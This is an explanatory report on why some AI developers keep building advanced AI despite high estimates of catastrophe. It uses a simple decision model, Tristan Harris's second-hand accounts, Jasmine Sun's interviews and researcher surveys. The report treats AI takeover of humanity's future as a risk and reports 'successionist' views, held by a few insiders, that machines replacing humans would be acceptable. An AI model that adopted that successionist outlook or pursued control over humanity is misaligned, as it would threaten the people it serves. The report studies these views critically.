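# Why Some AI Developers Accept a High Risk of Catastrophe

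## The question, and what can count as evidence of a motive

Some people who build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say that it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humanity, and they go on building it. Researchers had argued about this for years, but most other people first heard of it in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic as millions learned that people in the field routinely put the odds of human extinction at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Almost nobody would accept such odds from an airliner, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, had put the risk from AI at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had put it as high as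 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

Proposed explanations for why these developers build AI despite the risk include ambition, money, competition, a hope of transcendence that resembles religion, a sincere moral argument for building it first, and the belief that somebody will build it whatever anyone does. Several of these could produce exactly the same behaviour, which is the main reason their motives are hard to identify.

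### Terms

In this report, a *catastrophe* means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. A person's *p(doom)* is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do, and a *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task.

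*Racing* means developing AI faster than the developer thinks is safe in order to stay ahead of others. The definition depends on what the developer believes, so a lab that moves fast because it sees no danger is not racing in this sense.

P(doom) causes the most trouble of these terms because it looks more precise than it is. An internet essay, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of its meanings: the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI arrives, or shortly after superintelligence does. Amodei's 25% covers outcomes that go very badly, which need not mean extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put more than 10% on human extinction within a decade, so the smaller number may well be the more alarming one. Estimates also span nearly the whole scale. Axios'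 *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% and the view of Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

Two people who give the same probability of catastrophe can mean different things by it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, splits an estimate into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will come, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert with no ignorance might hold 0.25, 0.75 and 0. Another might hold 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which means they have almost no evidence either way, and the little they have favors no catastrophe by three to one. Both will report a p(doom) of 25%. The difference matters for inferring motives, because a developer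 of the second kind can expect to learn a lot before the danger arrives, and may keep working without having accepted anything close to a one-in-four risk.

### Three positions that look alike from outside

When someone who builds frontier AI thinks the risk is low, their motives are not puzzling, though they may be badly wrong about the danger. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told a *New Yorker* writer that he had never worried about the technology. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collects these statements and others like them.

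Others think the risk is high and accept it. *Obsolete* reports, citing several independent sources, that Google's co-founder Larry Page thinks AI could kill us all and does not much mind, because he thinks superintelligent AI would be "just the next step in evolution".

Some developers think the risk is high but see no alternative. According to TechSpot (2026), Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, and complained that many people there had never taken in the stakes. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) saw the conviction Coxon described at Anthropic across the industry. He imagined that a future historian who compared what AI developers write with what they do would conclude that they were "poisoned by the conviction that they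 had no choice".

People often confuse these positions in public argument. A critic who says "they know it could kill us and they don't care" is describing Page, if the reports about him are right, but probably not Hubinger.

### A simple decision model

An example with numbers makes the differences easier to see. A builder deciding whether to develop a dangerous system scores their own success at 100 and a rival's success at 80, since most of the benefits would still reach everybody. They score catastrophe at −1,000 and nobody building the system at 0. They put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if they build the system and 25% if the rival does, because they trust their own precautions more. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and only the pattern matters.

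Building then scores 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. Leaving it to the rival scores 0.75 × 80 − 0.25 × 1,000 = −190.

| Choice | Risk | Score if catastrophe = −1,000 | Score if catastrophe = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 20% | −120 | +60 |
| Leave it to the rival | 25% | −190 | +35 |
| Nobody builds | none | 0 | 0 |

In the first column of scores, building is a terrible idea, but it is still better than standing aside for the rival. The *stop option*, in which nobody builds the dangerous system or everybody waits, beats both. Building therefore wins only for someone who thinks the stop option is unavailable. *Fatalism*, the belief that advanced AI, or the catastrophe itself, will come whatever one does, removes the bottom row and leaves the other scores unchanged. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruling out the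 stop option: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

The argument for building does not require certainty that a rival would go ahead. Suppose that a builder's refusal would lead to a general halt with some probability, and that otherwise the rival would build. On these numbers, refusing is better than building once that probability passes about 37%, so a builder who gave a halt even odds ought to stop. "It's inevitable" therefore justifies building only if the rival would probably go ahead anyway, which is an empirical question.

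*Successionism*, the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good, changes a different entry. If replacement by machines counts as only −100, building scores 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = +60, which is also better than stopping, even without fatalism.

The other explanations fit in the same table. With the original values, building beats stopping whenever the risk is below about 9%, as people who think the danger is small would believe it is. Häggström (2025) discusses this kind of cut-off in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, using computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the largest probability of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI. Aaronson's own is 2%. A person who hopes that AI will abolish death might value success at far more than 100, and any value above 250 makes building beat stopping even at a 20% risk. At that risk,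 a fortune worth more than 120 points to the builder would also be enough by itself, if it arrives before anyone knows the outcome.

The argument for getting there first looks more fragile in the table than it sounds in speech. Building leads leaving it to the rival by 70 points, and 55 of those come from the builder's belief in being the safer pair of hands: put the builder's own risk at 25% as well, and the lead falls to 15. If the builder's own risk rises from 20% to anything over about 26%, while the rival's stays at 25%, standing aside becomes the better choice. Racing could easily do that much damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe and undermine safety research. They conclude that racing is in nobody's self-interest, given that cooperation and perhaps deterrence are available instead.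 (They use "AGI Racing" as a name for the opposite view, that powerful nations and companies serve their own interests by racing.)

Economists and philosophers have built fuller versions of this model, and their results depend on the same row. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hits winner and loser alike. Because the loss from a disaster appears in both players' payoffs, it cancels out when each compares moving now with moving second. The table shows a crude form of this. When both risks are 20%, building leads by 16 points, and it would do so even if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse. In Tan's full model, a larger shared catastrophe widens the range of conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

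Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a much more hopeful result. They model two states that choose between racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. Both race when they value winning highly enough relative to the disaster, especially when neither is ahead. As the states come to see losing control as worse, other outcomes become possible. In one, both prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other to get it. In another, pausing is simply each state's best choice. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is currently limited but growing.

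Much of the disagreement comes from the starting assumptions. Tan assumes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default, while Roussel and colleagues leave the opponent's choice open. Tan has in effect ruled out stopping from the start, and the dispute is over whether that is realism or fatalism. Neither paper is evidence of anyone's motive, because both work out what a rational, self-interested player would do, and a real developer may have quite different reasons.

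### What counts as evidence

Häggström warns that speculating about other people's psychology is "a fraught and potentially uncharitable exercise", but he does consider possible motives. He rules out ignorance, since the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. He proposes four others: the thought that someone else will do it anyway, the belief that one's own company must get there before the others, a macho confidence in solving alignment in time, and ordinary commercial incentives. He thinks all four contribute. He may be right, but any of them could lead a developer to train the same model, so watching people build AI cannot show which motives they have. Historical parallels can't show this either. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, went through Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the physicists'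 reasons and found them eerily similar to what AI developers say now. Such parallels are a good source of hypotheses, but the evidence has to come from the developers themselves.

How common a belief is and why a particular person acts are separate questions that need different evidence. Surveys are the best evidence available on the first. A large anonymous survey reaches people who would never give an interview and gives them little reason to posture, so it can establish whether AI researchers in general worry about catastrophe. But surveys usually ask how likely a catastrophe is, not why respondents work on AI anyway, and most respondents do not decide what a frontier lab builds. Polls of the general public are even less useful for studying developers' motives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a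 threat to human survival, which is relevant to politics but does not explain why anyone builds AI.

Private documents from the time are the most trustworthy evidence of a particular person's motives. Emails, diary entries and internal memos, such as those released when founders sue each other, record the reasons people gave before they knew the public would read them. They can also show that someone gave one reason in private and another in public. These documents can still mislead, because litigants quote the passages that help them, and people flatter and manoeuvre in private too, particularly with investors.

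The next kind of evidence is what people give up for a belief, which is a fair measure of how much it matters to them. Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. Signing a letter takes far less sacrifice. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who work at frontier labs, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, put their names to a letter that urged the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Thompson observes that most people who sign such letters then go back to building more powerful AI. Although actions are hard to fake, they are easy to misread. Continuing to build may be hypocrisy in some cases, but a builder who sees no option to stop would also ask the government to create one and keep building until it did.

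Statements on record rank third. They carry a name and a date, so others can hold the speaker to them. Their weakness is that the speaker usually has something to sell. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives get very rich. Other critics suspect the labs of talking up their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from newcomers.

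Obsolete tests the marketing theory by asking whether the heads of the biggest technology companies spread fear of extinction, as they should if it served the industry. Apart from Musk, they mostly play it down. This is decent evidence against an industry-wide ploy, but weaker evidence against the same charge when it is made about one young company in search of investors, whose interests differ from Amazon's. It helps more to look at when a person said something and what they stood to lose by saying it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. By November 2023, when he was running a famous company, he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct". In September 2026 he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". The 2015 remark probably deserves the most weight,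 because he had the least at stake when he made it.

Second-hand reports come last. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". If that is true, statements on record understate the fear, but no outsider can check it, and Coxon was arguing for a position. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", speaking, as Fortune (2026) noted, in a personal capacity. Marks is a good source on Marks's own views, but the claim about senior colleagues is hearsay. It is still better than an anonymous claim, because Marks is named and well placed to know. Such reports are stronger when several people make them independently and under their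 own names, and when the person described has had a chance to reply.

The size of the audience for Coxon's post is not evidence for what it says. The post passed 100 million views within days, against 6.1 million for a nearly identical one that Jan Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI in May 2024. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public anger over data centers and partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep running into it, whether or not it is true.

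## What AI insiders are reported to say in private

Others had reported before Coxon that AI developers are more frightened in private than in public. Two interviewers have come close to asking developers directly why they build something they think could kill everyone. One, an unnamed friend of the activist Tristan Harris, talked to senior people at the AI companies, and Harris repeated the friend's conclusions on a podcast in November 2025. The other, the journalist Jasmine Sun, interviewed researchers at frontier labs and described their answers in 2026.

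Earlier interviewers hardly encountered this puzzle. In 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had written papers for leading machine-learning conferences. About three quarters expected something like AGI eventually, but they disagreed about whether advanced AI would be hard to align. Those who thought it wouldn't be hard had no need to explain why they would accept a high risk. When Gates followed up some months later, about half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is a reason for caution about all such interviews, since an hour of questions can lead people to form opinions they didn't hold before.

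By early 2023 some developers were alarmed enough to look for outside help. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology. In a conversation with the writer Sam Harris, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he recalled that friends inside the AI labs called him that January to say the race between the companies was out of control. He and his co-founder Aza Raskin then interviewed what he calls the top 100 people in AI, and used the results in a presentation called *The AI Dilemma*, which they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The presentation was a warning rather than a study, but it shows that Tristan Harris had good access to these people.

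### The friend's summary

The report that made Harris's account famous came nearly three years later, on Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. The Singju Post published the transcript as *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). When Bartlett asked what really motivates the heads of the AI companies, Harris answered partly by quoting a friend who had just interviewed many people at the very top of those companies.

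The friend found that when he pressed these people on why they were doing it, many appealed to determinism, then said that digital life would inevitably replace biological life, and then claimed that this would be a good thing anyway. He thought their underlying motive was an emotional desire to meet the most intelligent entity they had ever met, along with "some ego religious intuition that they'll somehow be a part of it". They found it thrilling to start a fire and, since they felt they would die either way, preferred to light it and see what happened.

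This summary mixes beliefs that people could have stated to the friend with his own interpretation of them. People could have told him directly that they believed in determinism and the goodness of digital life. The emotional desire and the religious intuition are his diagnosis, and few executives probably described themselves as having an ego-religious intuition. He may have heard a *transcendence belief*, the hope that AI will let people escape death or human limits, or become part of something greater. He may also have heard ordinary excitement and found it creepy.

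The line "They feel they'll die either way" is ambiguous. It could mean that somebody else's AI will kill them if their own does not, which is fatalism. It could also mean that they will die of old age without AI, so they have less to lose by gambling on it than it seems, and the gamble might even save them. Someone who believes the first would gladly accept a worldwide halt if one were possible, while someone who believes the second might fight it. Bartlett picked out this line as especially accurate, but neither he nor Harris said which meaning they had in mind.

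The friend used the word "retreat" for how people reached these positions, which suggests that they produced the arguments under questioning, when earlier answers had failed. People often find reasons for what they have already decided to do, so developers may cite determinism when challenged but may be motivated by something else.

### How far the report can be trusted

The friend condensed an unknown number of conversations with developers into a few sentences, which Harris then made public. Harris did not name the friend, the people the friend had interviewed, or their companies. The phrase "a lot" of them is the only indication of how common the views were. Outsiders cannot tell whether the friend heard all of this from most of the people he met, or heard determinism from many of them and the part about the fire from only one.

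Bartlett's apparent confirmation of the report is also hearsay. He called it the perfect description of the private conversations and said it gave him goosebumps, but he had explained earlier in the interview that he usually hears about such conversations secondhand, from a trusted acquaintance who has met a particular chief executive. He also gave his confirmation after hearing the summary, and he and Harris know some of the same people, so their sources may overlap.

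Harris also said that someone had asked a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies what he would do if there were a 20% chance that everybody dies and an 80% chance of utopia. According to Harris, the co-founder answered that he would "clearly accelerate and go for the utopia". Bartlett said he had heard almost the same words from a friend, a very successful entrepreneur, about the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world". He had found the man's blasé manner shocking.

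The two accounts match so closely that both men may have heard about the same conversation through mutual friends. Neither claimed to have been in the room. The story may well be true, but it is best counted as one unconfirmed report rather than two.

Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In April 2026 Harris told another podcaster, Chris Williamson, that some people inside OpenAI expect to own the world economy and think, from "a kind of ego-religious intuition", that they will have built the god that replaces humanity. The transcript in The Singju Post (2026) does not mention the friend at this point. Harris is probably repeating the friend's phrase and applying it to OpenAI, but a listener could easily take the remark for new evidence about the company.

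The reports still have some value. Harris says that he talks to people at the top of the labs and that many of them are his friends, so he would probably notice if the summary were absurd. Determinism also appears in Sun's independent interviews. The rest of the summary is a decent source of hypotheses, but it is too weak to support accusations against particular people.

### What it would mean to take the 80/20 bet

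If the co-founder did say it, the decision model's threshold of 250 for a 20% risk implies that he thinks utopia would be at least a quarter as good as extinction would be bad. Many people might agree with that if it were put to them that way, though most would probably be reluctant to take the bet. The risk is ten times the 2% that Aaronson gave as his own limit.

Someone can accept the bet Harris describes without believing that AI development is inevitable. A co-founder who accepts it chooses the gamble knowing that stopping is an option, unlike a developer who says there is no choice. If most leaders of frontier labs thought this way, they would resist an enforceable worldwide halt, even though they now cite competition as their reason for continuing.

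But a hypothetical question with fixed odds leaves out the most attractive choice, which is to wait until the odds improve. Someone who prefers an 80% chance of utopia to no AI ever might still prefer a 98% chance in twenty years. The word "accelerate" suggests that the co-founder would not wait, and a private motive could strongly affect that decision. Harris says that some of these people think success would let them live forever. A person who hopes for that has a reason to hurry, since a sixty-year-old might not survive a twenty-year wait.

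### Credit for the end of the world

Harris also has his own theory of why the fear of extinction fails to restrain people who feel it. He describes three outcomes from the builder's point of view. In the best, the AI is aligned and controllable, and the builder becomes "God and emperor of the world". In the second, the AI is aligned but nobody controls it, so it runs everything, which the builder might not mind much. In the worst, the AI is neither aligned nor controllable, and it kills everyone. Harris argues that even this outcome deters the builder less than it should, because the builder would still be the person who gave birth to the digital god that replaced humanity.

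He contrasts this with nuclear war, which he calls an "omni-lose-lose" outcome. Each side knows that the other dreads it, which gives them some reason to trust each other and negotiate. With AI, he told Sam Harris in 2026, "The end of the world has your logo on it." The head of the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, might see a difference between a catastrophe caused by his own system and one caused by an American system, because his would leave behind a machine that speaks Chinese.

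The decision model can be used to test how much this motive could explain. In this test, the builder and the rival have the same 25% risk of catastrophe and the same score of 80 for success, so the only difference between them is who gets the credit. The test assumes that the builder would find the catastrophe slightly less awful for having built the fatal system, and so would score it at −900 instead of −1,000.

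| Choice | Score without credit | Score with credit |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −190 | −165 |
| Leave it to the rival | −190 | −190 |
| Nobody builds | 0 | 0 |

The builder has no reason to prefer going first unless it brings credit. With credit included, building scores 0.75 × 80 − 0.25 × 900 = −165, which is higher than −190. Harris is therefore right that a little vanity is enough to start a race between two people who would otherwise not care which of them built the system.

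The outcome in which nobody builds still scores 0, however, and the builder still prefers it by a wide margin. Credit would make building better than stopping only if it raised the score for the builder's own catastrophe above −240, which means cancelling more than three quarters of the loss. Anyone less vain than that has reason to race only if they believe a general halt is impossible or very unlikely. The vain builder should refuse to build if refusing has more than about a 13% chance of leading to a general halt. The threshold was 37% for the builder who trusted their own precautions more than the rival's, so on these numbers vanity is a much weaker reason to go ahead.

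Harris seems to recognise that this reasoning depends on fatalism. He told Bartlett that it all starts with the belief that AI is inevitable. He later called that belief an "ethical off-ramp", because people need not think of themselves as evil for building what somebody would have built anyway. He added that the belief helps to make itself true, because nobody tries to stop AI if everyone who builds or funds it thinks that no one can.

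Harris's contrast with nuclear war is less convincing. In the table, both builders prefer a joint halt to every other outcome, with or without credit, so they have the same basic reason to negotiate as two nuclear powers, but neither has assurance that the other will keep to a halt. Harris concludes more bleakly that people cannot rely on these leaders to turn back in time, because he adds the claim that they have "subconsciously" accepted the end of the world and of their own lives. He offers little evidence for this beyond a remark by Elon Musk about preferring to be around to see it. It is also odd to want the credit, since Harris admits that he does not know whose history book would record the achievement. A builder who wants it must care about a legacy that only machines would inherit, which already comes close to thinking that the machines are worthy heirs.

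### Competition in Harris's account

Tristan Harris also blames competition, not only the ego and the fire in his friend's summary. When Bartlett asked him whether Sam Altman cares about humanity, he replied that all these people do "on some level". He thinks the situation lets them override that care, because each can say that somebody else would otherwise build the thing that ends civilization. In his conversation with Sam Harris, he said that the arms race is the only story that matters about AI. The friend's summary does not mention competition, unless that is what the friend meant by determinism.

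Bartlett told a story that is also second-hand but fits the competitive explanation better than the religious one. A billionaire friend of his thinks nobody should build AI if there is even a 5% chance of the outcomes people fear. Some of the billionaire's friends run AI companies and put the chance much higher, but feel caught in a race to reach the point where AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

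Harris and Raskin describe a race that is mostly about dominance. In Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), a student asked them whether profit alone could explain why companies keep releasing harmful products, and Raskin called that explanation a pet peeve of theirs. They describe a loop instead. A company launches an impressive model, which attracts millions of users. The users supply training data, and their numbers help the company raise money from investors for researchers, chips and data centers. All of this goes into the next model, and the company that completes the loop fastest pulls ahead. The race ends at AGI, and lawsuits and lost jobs look like acceptable damage compared with arriving second and perhaps living under the winner's power forever.

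Fear of a rival's power would be a stronger reason to race than vanity. If the builder in the original table expects the rival to dominate them, and so scores the rival's success at −100 instead of +80, the score for letting the rival build falls from −190 to −325. The score for building stays at −120, so its advantage grows from 70 points to 205. But the bottom row is unchanged, so a builder with this fear should eagerly support any halt that also binds the rival.

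Harris thinks people also exaggerate the danger of losing to China. He says that those who invoke China start by worrying about AI that nobody can control and then, without noticing the switch, imagine a Chinese AI that obeys Beijing perfectly. A rival can dominate the world only with a system that stays under control, and Harris sees no reason to think China's would if America's would not. He also expects the Chinese Communist Party to care a great deal about losing control of AI, since keeping control matters to it more than anything else.

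### Sun's interviews

Sun's evidence is much closer to its source, because she lives in San Francisco and knows many AI researchers socially. She worked for four years as a product manager at the newsletter company Substack. She calls her approach an "anthropology of disruption". Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed her about it on June 4, 2026, for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good.

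For a personal project, Sun held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers from frontier labs, including friends, acquaintances and strangers. She asked for their broad views about AI, how optimistic or pessimistic they were, and what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost everybody, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. They thought it was a scary time and that there would not be many jobs left. She then asked why they were building the technology and whether it felt dissonant. Sun told Qureshi that a belief in something like a 10% chance of killing everybody is not uncommon among researchers at the labs, and that she probably would not build AI if she believed it herself.

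Sun did not choose the people she interviewed at random, and she has published no count of these interviews or list of questions, so her evidence cannot show what share of researchers hold a view. It also concerns jobs more than extinction. Sun explains in *notes on AI, labor, and China* that her *New York Times* essay on the subject drew on more than 50 interviews, but these included economists and policymakers as well as technical researchers. Still, she heard the answers herself, reports them under her own name, and, unlike the friend's summary, separates common views from rare ones.

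She thinks the most common answer is probably optimism. Researchers admit the harms and risks, but believe that if AI goes right it will end disease, make goods and services far cheaper, and free people from demeaning work. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, building beats stopping in the decision model as soon as success scores a little over 111, only slightly more than the 100 in the original table. A researcher who gives 10% and hopes for a world without disease may have weighed the two and decided that the gamble is worth it, though that doesn't settle whether they are entitled to take it on everybody else's behalf.

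Sun was more bothered by the determinism she found, a broad sense that technology follows a set path and that somebody will build superintelligence whatever any one person does. She says an Anthropic researcher might be quite worried about the work and still reason that if Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on. The researcher could then easily conclude that they can at least help make the result safer or, more comfortably, that "I might as well get my bag". In her experience, many people reach both conclusions.

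### Escaping the underclass

The money matters because of a theory, which spread through Silicon Valley around 2025, that people have only a few years left to build wealth before AI and robots can do all the work. After that, the theory goes, everyone will stay in their current class. The rich will own the machines, and everyone else will belong to a *permanent underclass* with nothing to sell. Sun (2026) notes in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* that most economists and AI experts do not expect this.

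In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, Sun told the political scientist Rory Truex that the phrase "permanent underclass" is largely a meme, and that she does not think most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe it. She takes it seriously because people act on it. Young workers tell her they have to take a job at an AI lab to escape the underclass. A friend doing a PhD in AI at Berkeley told her that about half her cohort had decided to graduate early to join the labs, and had chosen dissertation topics to suit that plan. Independent writers and policy advocates Sun knows have also joined the labs.

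Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told her on the record that people feel there will not be many chances to make money in future. He said many of them are "just cogs in the machine", even if they find it distasteful to profit from technology that might kill everyone. This motive is rather different from greed as people usually picture it. A researcher who fears that AI will eliminate paid work may help build it because they see a few years of lab salary as insurance for their children.

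Money of this kind explains an employee's choice much more easily than a founder's. In the decision model, the builder's decision changes the chance of catastrophe, but a junior engineer's decision to take a job hardly affects it. Because the engineer faces roughly the same risk either way, even a moderate salary can be reason enough to accept. This is the *replaceability argument*, which holds that one's own work adds no risk because someone else would do it. It sounds most reasonable from employees whom the lab could quickly replace.

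The argument that someone else would do the work anyway sounds much less reasonable from the researchers labs most want to hire. Sun argues that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs shape the technology, and she points to the $100 million pay packages that companies have offered to hire researchers away from competitors. Offers that large suggest that these researchers are hard to replace.

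### The few who would not mind losing control

Sun also met people who did not care whether humans stay in charge, or would prefer that they did not. She calls their views "successionist-lite". One man told her at a conference workshop that while everyone else there worried about what would happen to humans after AGI, he worried that "the monkeys", meaning people, might still be in charge. Another, whom she describes as very influential in AI, said on a walk that he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

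These remarks resemble the second and third positions in the friend's summary, but Sun, unlike the friend, describes the views as niche and does not think they are common within the labs. The disagreement may be partly due to who was talking. The friend interviewed people at the very top, and the people Sun quotes on this subject were prominent figures she met while reporting, so the view might be more common among leaders than among the researchers who work for them. It is just as possible that the friend made a striking minority view sound common. Sun deserves more trust on how common the views are, because she was there and gave the less alarming account despite an obvious professional incentive to give the more alarming one.

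Qureshi raised the possibility that people who say such things are posturing. Sun conceded that some of it is edgy humour, but said she watches jokes and memes because they let people express what they cannot otherwise say and influence what people do. She could point to career choices as evidence that talk of a permanent underclass affects behaviour, but she offered no comparable evidence for successionism, so some of these men may have been showing off.

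Sun describes a fashion for "vice signaling" in Silicon Valley, where a startup can win admiration by promising to automate all human labour or to help people cheat on everything. "Doomer" has become the lowest-status label there. In her account, this is mainly true of startups and venture capital, where many people believe that technological progress is the source of all prosperity and that those who would slow it down would have kept everyone working on farms. It is less true inside the labs, which employ many doomers and where the alarm of pioneers like Geoffrey Hinton has made safety research respectable.

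### Why private talk is not always franker

Sun noticed that people in the tech industry were gloomier about jobs in private, but "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". Some told her they wanted her to write about the danger because their employers restricted what they could say themselves. Her account is direct evidence of the gap between private fear and public optimism that Coxon, Harris and Bartlett all describe, although it concerns unemployment rather than extinction.

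The fear that AI executives express in private is not always sincere, and can be a way to recruit researchers. Sun points out that an executive who cares little about safety may pretend to care, because many of the best researchers do care and would otherwise work elsewhere. She suspects that much of Altman's talk about safety to the AI community has had this purpose.

This complicates an argument that Sun makes elsewhere. She told Truex that Altman and Dario Amodei have softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepare to sell shares to the public, and she concludes that the earlier warnings were sincere because they stopped when they became costly. The inference is fair, but she also told Qureshi that the labs spoke mostly to investors and technical talent for their first five years and only later had to win over the public. A company that always said what its audience wanted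 to hear would have softened its warnings at the same time. Amodei may well have meant what he said, but the softening is weak evidence that he did.

### The same determinism in China

Sun spent part of the spring of 2026 in China, where she met teams from nearly all the important AI and robotics labs and asked ordinary people whether the technology worried them. She describes Chinese attitudes as "techno-determinist pragmatism" rather than the optimism outsiders often report. By this she means that people assume AI is coming and that anyone who does not use it will lose their place to someone who does. The AI researchers she met spoke eagerly of building their own replacements, which was how they defined AGI.

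Sun hears much the same determinism in San Francisco and China, but some San Francisco researchers use it to justify building something they fear, while people in China mostly take it as a reason to adapt. They think this way partly for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The government supports the technology and represses organised dissent, so her relatives could hardly imagine protesting. Competition for office jobs was already fierce, and older people have seen their standard of living rise year after year along with new technology. Sun adds that censorship distorts what people say about the economy, which makes it hard to know how much worry goes unspoken.

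The future in China is less fixed than this attitude implies. Delivery drivers have organised, and people in Wuhan protested against robotaxis. According to Sun, people in Chinese policy circles told the China scholar Matt Sheehan that the Wuhan protests had helped prompt officials to take up labour legislation. Sun's aunt, who works for a state-owned company, told her that AI now lets two people do the work of three. Her aunt does not expect layoffs, because the government has promised state employees that they will not lose their jobs to AI.

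## What surveys of AI researchers show

Sun could describe what researchers at frontier labs told her, but not how many of their colleagues would have said the same. Surveys can measure how common such beliefs are, and three have asked AI researchers about catastrophe in different ways. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, let researchers name their main worry in their own words. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Their survey is part of a series run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites the next survey in the series as evidence that independent experts are worried too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree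 on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a much smaller survey to examine how well researchers know the ideas behind the warnings.

| Survey | Date | Responses | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | Probability of extinction or similar | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, reported by Alexander | 2024 | 1,580 | Probability of extinction or similar | Over half gave at least 10% |
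| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | Whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |

*Existential risk* usually means a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. Quoting only one row of this table can make AI researchers look terrified or nearly indifferent.

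### Inevitability and the wish for speed

The UCL survey is the most useful one for studying fatalism. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from authors who had posted papers in AI and related fields to an online archive since 2020. Between June 20 and July 22, 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the invitations. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6% because it counts everyone who started. The team first published its results in March 2025, in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices*, which lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among the findings.

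Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and 25% chose neither. Those who agreed were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Across the whole sample, 29% wanted this and four in ten did not, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

Those totals limit how strong the link can be. Even if everyone in the 29% also thought AGI inevitable, they would make up only about 57% of the people who think so. If the two views are positively linked, the true share is between 29% and 57%. At least four in ten people who think AGI is inevitable therefore do not support developing AI as fast as possible.

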